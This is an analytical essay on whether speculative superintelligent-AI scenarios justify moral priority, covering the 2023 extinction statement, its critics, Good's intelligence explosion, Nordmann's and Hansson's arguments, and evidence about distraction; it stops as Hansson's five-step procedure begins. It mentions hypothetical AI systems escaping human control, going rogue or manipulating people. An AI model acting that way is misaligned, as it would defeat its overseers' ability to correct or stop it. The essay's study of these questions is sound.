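# Speculative Scenarios of Superintelligent AI: Can They Justify Moral Priorities, and What Evidence Should Be Required?

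## What is the dispute, and what do its terms mean?

Superintelligent AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system that would greatly outperform the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some researchers and executives hold that preventing a disaster from such a system should be one of humanity's top moral priorities. Their critics reply that priorities should be based on what is actually happening, and that nobody has shown how such a system could be built. Part of the disagreement is about facts, and part comes from loose use of words such as "possible", "risk" and "scenario".

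The best-known expression of the worry is a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", as should dealing with other threats to whole societies, such as nuclear war and pandemics. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers kept the statement short to open up discussion, because people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The statement gives no probability or date for extinction and does not explain how it would happen.

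Replies came the same day. The linguist Emily Bender accused "AI bros" of shouting "Look a monster!" to distract from data theft, wasteful energy use and the spread of bias (quoted in Goudarzi, 2023). Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, answered that other AI risks are as important and "much more urgent". Earlier warnings that spring had drawn similar replies. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, asked readers to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". When an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

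These replies mix two arguments. The argument from present harms is a claim about value, that moral attention and resources should go to harms now occurring before imagined future ones. The distraction claim is a causal one, that attention to superintelligent AI reduces attention to present harms. Bender's remark is an example of the distraction claim, as is much of the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which argues that doomsday talk fuels competition between nations and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the debate. Either argument could be wrong even if the other is right. For example, present harms might still deserve priority even if talk of extinction distracted no one from them.

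The two camps are also less sharply divided than the quarrel suggests. The Center for AI Safety itself called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan, who helped word the statement and gather signatures, trace both present and future harms to shared causes, such as commercial pressure to release systems before anyone has checked them properly. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports a policy working group's view that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both warrant urgent attention.

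### From Good's machine to Bostrom's book

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, described the idea long before the companies now arguing over it existed. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can. Good thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in AI capability as each system improves its successor, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

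Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spells out the key step in the argument. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a better machine than any they can design. Since people designed the first machine, that machine can design one better than itself. The same holds for its successor, so a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows, provided that each one meets a condition that is easy to overlook, which is that it does what it is capable of doing.

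Good's paper opens with the claim that man's survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", so it was not mainly a warning. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that later writers almost always drop this opening, along with the condition about docility. Three decades later Good still expected such a machine, but in a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines.

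Academics mostly ignored the paper. According to Chalmers, the idea was discussed instead in internet forums, popular books and workshops, under the name "singularity", which the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced in 1983 and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised in 2005. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the most gifted people in almost every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skill. Most later writing follows this definition in substance. It deliberately excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can but are worse than one person at many others, such as holding a conversation. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes an institute whose express aim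 is to make a catastrophic intelligence explosion less likely. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) centred on the control problem, which is how people could control what a superintelligent system would do. Bostrom thought the problem was hard enough to justify starting research immediately, even if such machines were decades away.

### A moral claim, an evidential claim and a political claim

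Someone who objects to the 2023 statement may be making any of three claims. The moral claim is that harms already happening come first. The evidential claim is that nobody needs to take a feared system seriously until someone has shown that people could build it. The political claim is that a law may restrict people only to prevent demonstrated dangers. These claims are logically independent, and a defender of the statement might deny any of them.

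Suppose three legislators, Amara, Boris and Chen, must divide a research budget and vote on a bill to license the largest AI training runs. Amara accepts only the moral claim. She would spend the budget on people wronged by faulty welfare software, because they are suffering now. But she thinks superintelligent AI is a credible danger, even though nobody has shown how it would come about, and she votes for the bill, which costs the budget nothing. Boris accepts only the evidential claim. He will not believe in the danger until someone shows him how it could come about. If someone did, he would rank it above present harms, because far more people would stand to lose. He votes for the bill anyway, because he thinks a legislature may insure against dangers its members do not believe in. Chen accepts only the political claim. He finds the danger credible and more serious than any present harm,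 and he would spend the whole budget on it. But he votes against the bill, because he thinks the state should not restrict anyone on the basis of a scenario.

None of these positions is self-contradictory, and real writers hold views like Amara's. Lazar and colleagues deny that preventing extinction from AI is a global priority, but they grant that the advances of 2023 may have raised the chance of some future system going rogue. They also endorse the precautionary principle, which permits or requires protective action before scientists have established a harm. Good offers a complementary example from 1965, when he was confident that people could build the machine and concluded that they should hurry.

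### Four grades of possibility

The evidential claim depends on what "could build" means, and "possible" has at least four relevant senses, each stricter than the last.

The weakest sense of "possible" requires only that a description not contradict itself. A ship that travels faster than light is possible in this sense, although physics as now understood forbids it, while a round square is not. A stricter sense requires consistency with the laws of nature. Moving Jupiter into orbit around another star would break none of those laws, though no human project could plausibly do it. A still stricter sense requires that humans be technically able to achieve the thing. A powered aeroplane was possible in this sense in 1800, because people did eventually build one, but nobody alive then could have listed the steps. The strictest sense requires a known way to do it. Next winter's influenza vaccine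 may not exist yet, but its manufacturers can say what they will do at each stage.

The aeroplane is the awkward case because it is very hard to establish beforehand that something is achievable when nobody yet knows how to do it, though this is easy to recognise afterwards. An observer in 1800 could see from birds that heavy bodies can fly, but this did not prove that people could make one fly with an engine.

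Writers on superintelligent AI move between these senses, sometimes within a few pages. Chalmers quotes a 1996 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a founding figure in AI safety, which assumes that computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' subjective time. Once machines as able as humans do the designing, each doubling of their speed halves the calendar time needed for the next. The doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years in total, at which point speed would be infinite. The series contains no contradiction, but Chalmers points out that the laws of physics rule out its end point. He draws the weaker conclusion that machines might far exceed human speed and intelligence, because human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits on either.

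Chalmers argues separately that humans can achieve AI, because the brain is a machine that people will in time be able to simulate closely. In 2010 he wrote that the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and that nobody had come close. He therefore held that superintelligence was probably achievable, but that no route to it was known. Bostrom made a similar distinction in 1998, when he observed that studies of physical feasibility cannot settle when something will happen. Others reject even the general prospect. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), called true AI "utterly implausible".

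A mere possibility is something that nobody has ruled out but for which nobody has given positive evidence. A development pathway is a sequence of technical steps, each with some support, that leads from present systems to the feared one. A pathway requires much more than the absence of a disproof, but less than the vaccine maker's certainty about every stage.

### Scenarios, forecasts and thought experiments

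A scenario describes one course that events might take. It is speculative if it depends on a technology or event that nobody has yet shown to be achievable. A forecast attaches a date or a probability to an outcome, so later events can be evidence against it. An answer on the website Edge gives a scenario without a forecast. It describes a "seed AI" that rewrites itself into ever smarter versions, but says that nobody is in a position to know whether human-level AI will take decades or centuries.

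Chalmers lists several forecasts about superintelligence, and their record is already mixed. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky in 1996 expected a singularity by 2021. Neither happened by its date, though Yudkowsky had disowned his estimate well before then. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Chalmers himself put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised if it arrived within three decades. A missed date refutes the forecast but not the scenario. Good's argument about what would follow *if* someone built the machine is no weaker because he got the year wrong. But a scenario with neither a date nor a probability can never turn out false, which is a reason to treat it with caution.

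A thought experiment doesn't require anyone to believe that what it describes could happen. Maslen (2015), in *Speculating about technology in ethics*, gives the example of the God Machine, an imaginary computer that prevents terrible crimes by altering people's intentions. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson use it to examine the value of freedom, without suggesting that anyone build it. Maslen worries about cases that fall between such thought experiments and practical advice, such as whether surgeons should have to take a perfectly safe pill that abolishes fatigue. Considering that case may reveal something about professional duty, but a medical college cannot use it to decide what to require about modafinil, a real drug that has side effects and affects people differently. Her rule is that the more a writer has to invent about a technology, the more theoretical the conclusions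 should stay. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann has a related complaint, that people begin by asking what would follow if a technology existed and slip into assuming that it will exist.

### Existential risk and expected value

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* quotes a definition with the same two parts, the destruction of intelligent life that began on Earth or a lasting reduction of its potential. A catastrophe can kill a large part of the population without being existential, if the survivors recover. A tyranny that could never end would be existential even if everyone survived. The 2023 statement mentions only extinction, which is narrower. Brauner and Chan warn of "human marginalization or even extinction", and the marginalization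 would also be existential if it were drastic and permanent.

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Price and Connelly (2023) supply figures for an example in *Nature and the Machines*, a reply to an editorial in *Nature*. The space shuttle Challenger carried seven people when it exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure in 1 launch out of 100,000, whereas engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. If we count only deaths, so that a safe flight counts as zero, the expected loss per launch is 7 × 1/100,000, or 0.00007 deaths, using the managers' figure and 7 × 1/100, or 0.07 deaths, using the engineers'. These are averages over many launches at the same risk. The thousandfold difference comes entirely from the probability, since the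 number of deaths in a failure is seven in both calculations.

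## Should moral concern go first to harms that are already happening?

The argument from present harms predates the dispute over the 2023 statement. In *If and Then*, the philosopher and historian of science Nordmann (2007) made a careful version of it about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. By then, much had been written about the ethics of using nanotechnology for immortality, thought-reading machines and redesigned human bodies, none of which existed. Nordmann thought that the people who welcomed such things and the people who dreaded them were making the same mistakes. He raises three objections, some of which apply better to superintelligent AI than others.

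### Nordmann's case against speculative ethics

Nordmann calls one of these mistakes foreshortening. It happens when someone asks what would follow if a technology existed, and then treats the answer as a problem that people already face. His clearest example is immortality. If people could one day stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment from someone amounted to murder. Nordmann calls this conditional "perfectly legitimate". But it easily loses its "if" and turns into the claim that anybody who now questions whether biomedical research can deliver immortality is complicit in murder. People today then seem to have a duty to support research into the treatment, however remote its prospects, even though nobody has shown that it is achievable.

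Measured progress can make foreshortening harder to notice. Nordmann quotes the minutes of a workshop on devices that let totally paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. The patients managed 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute in 2006. According to the minutes, a similar rate of progress might let them communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann accepts the figures but denies that they belong to a trend towards transmitting thoughts, because picking out letters with effort may not be an early stage of anything like speech. People who extrapolate from AI test scores likewise have to show that the scores measure progress towards the particular system they fear.

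Nordmann accepts some conditionals about the future. He contrasts immortality with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if current warming trends continue. This warning led people to ask whether the trends would continue and whether anyone could stop them, not to develop an ethics for life under water. Both questions concern present conditions, which scientists can study. The warning also does not depend on a scientific breakthrough or a technology that does not exist yet.

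The 2023 statement on superintelligent AI, like the Dutch warning, is meant to keep its "if" from coming true, whereas the immortality argument is meant to bring its "if" about. But superintelligent AI, like immortality, requires new capabilities, which a rising sea does not. Anyone who wants others to treat the AI conditional like the Dutch one should therefore provide evidence, as climate scientists did, that a present trend leads to the feared result.

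Nordmann discusses AI only briefly. Bostrom had written in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann thinks this argument treats ignorance as if it made both outcomes equally likely. He compares it to creationists demanding equal standing because biologists cannot prove evolution absolutely. Bostrom's wording partly supports this reading, since he also called the assumption that AI is impossible or thousands of years away "at least as unwarranted" as its opposite. But Bostrom concludes only that the possibility deserves consideration, which is compatible with thinking it unlikely. Nordmann's objection applies better to people who argue that a scenario deserves resources now because nobody has ruled it out. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed tests for that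 step.

Nordmann next objects that ethical concern is scarce, so nobody should waste it on incredible futures while real developments go unexamined. His example in *If and Then* is deep-brain stimulation, in which doctors implant electrodes to treat tremor or severe depression. The treatment already had what he calls an "amazing and disturbing influence" on patients' movements and moods while ethicists were busy with machines that might read thoughts.

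Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, turned this into an argument about the value of what ethicists could otherwise have done with their time. In a book on nanoethics, the editors had argued that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared for a disruptive technology. Nordmann and Rip replied that this leaves out the work that ethicists neglect meanwhile. For example, ethicists had largely ignored the remote monitoring of patients, though it was likely to change how people deal with doctors and hospitals. By 2009 nanoethics had its own journal and more than 100 papers and reports. Nordmann and Rip do not count how many of these were speculative or what they displaced, so their conclusion that too much other work was neglected rests on a few examples.

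Nordmann's remaining objection is that questions about radically changed people are unintelligible. A person can intelligibly wish to play the piano like Glenn Gould, because practice is a familiar way to improve. But nobody can say what it would mean to improve human beings as a whole. Nordmann thinks there is no standpoint from which to judge whether a world with more people like Martin Luther King or Mahatma Gandhi would be an improvement, since people's wants and values come from the lives they actually lead.

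This objection has little force against a warning of extinction, because people can understand that everyone would die without imagining being a different kind of creature. It has more force against promises of what superintelligent AI would do for humanity, and perhaps against the fear of human marginalization, since people may struggle to say what a good life would be in a society run largely by machines.

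One passage in Nordmann's paper makes it harder to use against concern about superintelligent AI. He says that people can recognise a reasonable extrapolation without judging how plausible it is, for example by seeing that it underwrites research that someone is currently funding. Such visions are open to criticism now because they already shape what scientists do. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) quotes the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman, as saying that his company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities. Altman may be wrong, but when a company spends money on the strength of such a vision, the vision is already affecting the present, and by Nordmann's own criterion ethicists need not wait to examine it.

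### Is speculation really the problem?

In 2008 a critic called Nordmann's complaint about speculation a red herring. The critic argued that if ethicists refused to discuss scenarios they considered too speculative, scientists would have to work without ethical guidance, and some of the most important ethical projects would be ruled out. On this view, ethicists, scientists and others should concentrate on maximising whatever is most valuable, and an issue does not come first merely because it is current or likely to arise. Even an improbable outcome can be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough.

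This reply addresses only the scarcity of ethical concern. The critic explicitly set aside Nordmann's complaints that speculative writers make remote scenarios look more probable than they are and that there is a problem of unintelligibility. The critic thought neither complaint made a compelling case against speculation by itself, and the unintelligibility problem arguably did not exist.

Setting the first complaint aside was a mistake, because the critic's own rule depends on probabilities. Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, but after years of reading about it an ethicist comes to think the chance is 1 in 10. If she ranks problems by expected value, she will value work on this one a hundred times too highly and neglect present harms while sincerely trying to do the most good. The critic also concedes more to Nordmann than it seems, since only people with limited time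 need a rule for dividing it. The two sides disagree about whether a harm's happening now is a good guide to where effort is most valuable.

Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, offer a different defence of speculation. They argue that imaginary technologies can make present harms easier to see. They discuss writing about the artificial placenta, a device not yet built that would take over from pregnancy. Some authors ask what would happen if hospitals had one today. Doctors who already see a pregnant woman's interests as opposed to those of her fetus could use the device to coerce her, and white women might have a choice about it while black women did not. These scenarios draw attention to injustice that already exists in care. Johnson and Romanis defend such work on condition that its authors explain its value and do not treat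 the technology as inevitable.

Stories about superintelligent AI could serve the same purpose, for instance by drawing attention to how few people already control the largest systems. The 2023 statement, by contrast, is a request for resources to prevent the future event itself, so prevention has to compete with other uses of those resources.

### The argument returns for AI

Luciano Floridi called the fear of superintelligent machines a distraction in 2016, and this became a standard reply after the open letters of 2023. DAIR made a similar objection to the pause letter, saying that it ignored exploited workers and other harms already under way. Later that year Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues answered the extinction statement at more length in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. All four are AI researchers, and one is a vice president at Google. They argue that governments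 pass only so many laws in a year and that academics cannot study every danger at once. They compare AI to asteroids. Everyone agrees that a large asteroid could wipe out humanity, yet societies spend little on deflecting them because a strike is improbable and other problems are more pressing. Richards and colleagues deny that existential risk from AI belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but they do not want research on it to stop.

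The bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) make this case in *AI and the falling sky*. Their title refers to a Buddhist tale in which a hare feels a fruit fall on its head, decides that the earth is ending, and starts a stampede. They worry that headlines about extinction push aside questions of fairness, such as who benefits from AI and who bears its burdens. But they also recommend taking existential risk seriously "alongside other urgent ethics concerns", a milder position than their title suggests. The artist and researcher Dejan Grba is less conciliatory, complaining in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) that scholars of existential risk prefer contemplating dangers from AI to studying calamities for which there is plenty of factual data.

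Loi, Müller and Spielkamp write for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how AI affects people's rights. They too say they take long-term risks seriously, and they grant that work on present harms and work on future harms could in theory inform each other. They think this no longer works once people calculate that preventing extinction outweighs everything else. They also repeat Nordmann's complaint about foreshortening, arguing that people who treat superintelligence as inevitable stop asking what kinds of AI system society wants and ask only how to make the coming system share human values.

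None of these writers sets out the whole argument step by step. A version that most of them could probably accept is this:

1. AI systems are already harming people.
2. A disaster from superintelligent AI has not happened and may never happen.
3. Attention, money and legislative time are limited, so spending them on one concern leaves less for the other.
4. People who are suffering harm now have a stronger claim on these resources than people who might suffer harm later.
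5. Work on present harms also lowers the risk of a later disaster, so putting it first costs little.
6. Therefore, moral concern and resources should go first to present harms.

Few people dispute that AI systems are already harming people. Jecker and colleagues describe a preliminary study in which GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, recommended different diagnoses and treatments depending on a patient's race, ethnicity or gender. They also mention racially biased systems that police and courts use for predictive policing, sentencing and parole, and an American lawyer fined $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. These harms vary widely in seriousness, so the fact that a harm is happening now doesn't show how much it matters. A prison sentence based on a biased score is a grave wrong, whereas the fine was a modest penalty for a careless professional.

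The fact that the feared disaster has not happened proves little by itself, because only harms that have not yet happened can be prevented. A town that paid for fire engines but never for wiring inspections would be attending only to actual fires, and it would have more of them. A more serious objection is that the disaster may never happen, since inspectors know that faulty wiring starts fires and nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent AI. This is a reason to give the danger less weight rather than none, and how much less depends on the evidence.

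### How much follows from scarcity?

Public attention is harder to treat as limited than a fixed budget or a parliamentary session, because interest in a subject can grow. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that worrying about extinction can lead people to consider many other ways in which AI might go wrong. But they accept that there may be some trade-offs. Someone worried about bias might put effort into cleaning training data, which may do nothing about the dangers that someone else expects from a superintelligent system.

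Even where resources are fixed, it is unclear what "first" means. The more sensible reading is that present harms should get the larger share. If it meant that people should spend nothing on future dangers until they have dealt with present harms, they would never spend anything on future dangers, because there will always be present harms. Richards and colleagues reject that second reading when they say that some research on extinction is worthwhile.

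A cause can deserve a larger share of resources overall without being the best use of the next pound or the next researcher. Suppose 100 researchers study biased hiring software and 2 study loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system acting against their intentions. Someone who thinks bias is ten times as important could still send the next recruit to the smaller group, if a 101st bias researcher would have little left to discover. If the numbers were reversed, the same reasoning would favour bias. Loi and colleagues believe that work on distant risks already gets disproportionate resources. If they are right, that is a good reason to move money towards present harms, but it depends on the current distribution, which could change within a few years.

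### Do present victims have a stronger claim?

The premise that present victims have the stronger claim is the most important one morally, and people defend it in several ways.

Jecker and colleagues argue that people who never exist because AI has ended the human race "are not wronged by never having existed". They are answering writers such as the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks it parochial to favour the people alive now over the far greater number who could live later. Many philosophers would side with Jecker and colleagues on this. But their argument does not answer most of the ordinary case for preventing extinction, which is that extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time, more than eight billion people. If it happened within a few decades, the victims would include most of today's children.

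Another defence appeals to partiality. Many people think it right to care more for their own family and community than for strangers, and Jecker and colleagues find support for this in *ubuntu*, an African ethic that they describe as "family first". On this view, utilitarians are wrong to weigh everyone's well-being equally. But while partiality can justify favouring the living over remote generations, it doesn't justify favouring a living person whom biased software is harming today over a living person, perhaps the same one, whom a disaster would kill in twenty years. African thinkers also differ on how to regard future generations. Jecker and colleagues themselves cite the philosopher Kevin Behrens's view that many African thinkers regard past, present and future generations as one community.

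Rights offer firmer support for putting current harms first. Loi and colleagues hold that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of basic rights. A welfare office whose software wrongly stops people's payments must put this right, even if the money could do more good in a laboratory studying superintelligence. But a charitable foundation that had nothing to do with the software has to choose whom to help, and it violates nobody's rights by paying for the laboratory instead of the claimants' lawyers. The argument from rights therefore applies most strongly to those causing the harm, including AI companies. It also applies to governments, since they have a duty to protect citizens from abuse by others, but that duty covers future abuses as well as current ones.

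Fairness is also relevant, because extinction would strike rich and poor alike, whereas many present harms fall on people who were already badly off. Jecker and colleagues give the example of Mozambique, where about 90 per cent of people lack internet access and the average household contributes no digital data at all, so the designers of AI systems easily overlook its needs. Anyone who thinks the worst-off have a special claim to help has a reason to favour present harms of this kind, apart from the amount of suffering involved. This seems the best argument for treating present victims differently from possible future ones. It justifies giving extra weight to some present harms, but not ignoring a disaster in which the same people would die.

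The remaining argument for putting present harms first is that a present victim certainly exists, and often someone knows how to help. Richards and colleagues make this point about manipulation. They say that training people and building software to resist AI scams is a definite project, whereas guessing how a superintelligent system might manipulate people yields no concrete measures. This is a strong practical reason to help the present victim, but it concerns the chances of success, so it would also favor one present harm over another if only one had a known remedy.

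### Do the two concerns share remedies?

If work on present harms also prevented later disasters, people could put present harms first and give up little. Richards and colleagues end their essay with the hope that attending to probable harms may prevent the improbable one. Brauner and Chan, on the other side of the dispute, also trace both kinds of harm to shared causes. For example, keeping AI systems out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons would guard against flawed software today and more capable software later. Loi and colleagues describe a longer causal chain, in which human rights violations weaken democracies, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and states that cannot cooperate cannot deal with existential threats. They think this route to collapse is as plausible as an AI system with the wrong goals, though they concede that whether such routes are neglected needs empirical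 research.

Swoboda and colleagues examine a stronger version, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. Its premise is that AI could threaten humanity's existence only through human failings, such as recklessness, greed or poor regulation. On this view, there are good reasons to reduce those failings anyway, so there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues object that researchers may have to study the scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They also argue that the premise could become empty. If several research groups each act sensibly but someone combines their results into something dangerous, a defender can call the lack of coordination a human failing too. By that standard, every technological accident results from human failings, and the advice to reduce them gives no practical guidance. Another objection is that the argument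 treats AI like any other technology, although people would probably have only one chance to respond correctly if a superintelligent system did threaten their existence. Finally, Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people can overcome their failings well enough to manage such a danger.

Some remedies also conflict, so legislators have to choose between them. Richards and colleagues point out that limiting the open release of AI models might help prevent a system from escaping human control, but could make it harder for outsiders to inspect models and easier for a few companies to dominate the market.

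Their essay also claims that giving priority to existential risk may impair work on known harms, while "the converse is not true". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. If attention is limited, an hour that a regulator spends on biased hiring is an hour not spent on loss of control, and vice versa. The claim could be right only if remedies for present harms also dealt with the later danger, and their own example of open release shows that they don't always do so. They also mention research on existential risk that helps with present harms, such as ways of detecting manipulative behaviour that nobody programmed into a system.

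The premises about scarcity and shared remedies are in tension. Where the same remedies address present and future harms, scarcity hardly matters, because people worried about either can fund the same work. Where the remedies differ, putting present harms first leaves fewer resources for preventing future ones, and defenders of that priority have to show that the loss is justified. They can sometimes do so by appealing to rights, fairness or the chances of success, but not merely by pointing out that one harm is present and the other is future.

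### Does talk of superintelligent AI distract people?

The claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms is about cause and effect, so moral argument can't settle it. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the critics' argument from newspaper articles and blog posts. The critics say such talk is a distraction because it has increased hype and investment, helped technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, allowed companies to steer public discussion towards future risks, and led politicians to legislate for future systems. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has occurred, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, so they are not neutral observers, but readers can check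 their reasoning.

Funding for generative AI, which produces text or images, rose almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the most likely cause was ChatGPT, which attracted investors and also made more people worry about where AI was heading. If so, hype and worry rose together without either causing the other. This explanation is plausible, but they do not test it, and executives who described their own products as potentially catastrophic may still have impressed some investors.

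Swoboda and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation for executives' influence on policy. The tobacco and energy industries were influential long before anyone worried about AI, and they usually played down risks. As evidence against the claim that companies steer discussion towards the future, they cite Google's response in February 2024 to the biased and historically inaccurate output of its image generator, which its chief executive called "unacceptable" and took offline. They also cite OpenAI employees who complained to the American financial regulator that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted everyone to talk about dangerous future AI would have little reason to prevent such warnings. However, these are isolated incidents, and the complaint is an allegation.

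Their evidence about legislation is better, because it records what politicians did. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on harms already happening, from deepfakes and other fake content, but vetoed one on future catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. The British government's AI Safety Summit is a harder case for Swoboda and colleagues, since it did emphasise existential risk. They reply that international meetings naturally focus on global problems, just as climate summits focus on warming and leave habitat loss aside. That may explain the agenda, but it doesn't show that present harms lost no attention, because a summit has limited time.

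The most direct check they cite is from 2023, when Grunewald looked at Google searches and at the funding of organisations that work on AI ethics. He found that interest in ethics and current harms had held steady or grown while talk of existential risk was increasing. This counts against the crudest version of the distraction claim, that attention to present harms collapsed. It can't rule out that attention would have grown more without the talk of extinction. Suppose an index of searches about AI ethics rose from 100 to 120 in a year when ChatGPT made people more interested in AI, but would have risen to 150 without that talk. The talk would then have lowered the index by 30 points, even though the recorded figures show only growth.

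Survey experiments can deal with this problem on a small scale. Researchers randomly assign people to read about extinction, present harms or neither, then ask everyone how worried they are about bias or disinformation. With random assignment and a large enough sample, a difference between the groups is unlikely to come from anything but the reading. But these experiments measure opinions shortly after reading, not how institutions use their time. A parliamentary committee with one free afternoon can hold only one hearing, even if voters become more worried about both dangers. Neither surveys nor search figures show how the committee would otherwise have used that afternoon.

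Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder with roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good on the basis of evidence), had directed $336 million to AI safety research. They also inspected job advertisements at OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2025 and found fewer research posts on the effects of AI on society than on more speculative dangers. These facts support their complaint that the distribution is lopsided, but they don't show that concern about speculative dangers takes resources away from present harms. A donor who cares mainly about extinction might otherwise have spent the money on preventing pandemics, not on campaigns against biased software. A better test would track funders and legislative committees that took up existential risk at different times, and check whether their spending or hearings on present harms then fell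 behind those of similar bodies that had not taken it up.

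## When is a bare possibility a reason to act?

One argument for slowing AI development is that it might produce a system that destroys humanity, and nobody can prove that it won't. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this a mere possibility argument, because it bases a conclusion about what to do only on the possibility of some outcome. He developed the idea in a discussion of nanotechnology, *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005). Critics of nanotechnology feared that self-replicating machines might replace the human race, while enthusiasts hoped for tiny devices that would clear blocked arteries. Nobody knew whether people could build either. Hansson noticed that each side recognized the uncertainty in the other's predictions but played down the uncertainty in its own.

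A negative mere possibility argument is that people should not do something because it can lead to a bad outcome, while a positive one is that they should do something because it can lead to a good outcome. The fear that AI will destroy humanity and the hope that it will cure cancer can both be argued this way.

Engineers usually deal with danger by estimating probabilities. Decision theorists speak of risk when people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and of uncertainty when the probabilities are missing or too imprecise. Hansson adds "great uncertainty", when people may also not know what their options are, what could follow from each, or which experts to trust. He thinks the effects of technologies that don't exist yet mostly fall into this category. The usual calculations then help little, and people have to examine the structure of the arguments instead.

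### Easy to produce and hard to refute

A mere possibility argument can be a good one. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a new pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to think that it is, but he should obviously put it down, and he loses nothing by doing so. Suppose instead that someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ, because they might prove toxic after years of use. This argument is much less persuasive, since the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments.

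Such arguments are easy to produce because almost any action might have terrible consequences. Sending a dinner invitation could start a quarrel that ends in a war, and so could not sending one. The arguments are hard to refute because it is much harder to show that something cannot happen than to show that it is unlikely. As Hansson points out in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), scientists cannot prove with the certainty of arithmetic that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine never contributes to autism in any child. They also cannot prove this about merry-go-rounds or strawberry ice cream.

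People often respond to criticism of a mere possibility argument by replacing it with a better argument. In an example of Hansson's, a friend warns a smoker that cigarettes can kill him. The smoker replies that the newspapers say the same about eggs, meat and milk, and the friend answers that about half of smokers die prematurely because of smoking. The warning no longer rests on a mere possibility, so the reply about eggs no longer works against it. Someone who fears superintelligent AI could answer critics in the same way if the evidence were available.

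Where people have no such evidence, Hansson warns against considering only the possibilities that somebody has mentioned, or only those that support what one already believes. He later added that the danger of a biased selection is greatest when only one side of a debate has rich or passionate backers.

### The argument for slowing AI, in five steps

Hansson's full procedure for judging these arguments has five steps: look for possibilities that point the other way, evaluate all the possibilities scientifically, apply two symmetry tests, weigh how serious each possibility is, and ask which choice people could defend in retrospect. One such argument is that AI development should be slowed because it might produce a system that destroys humanity.

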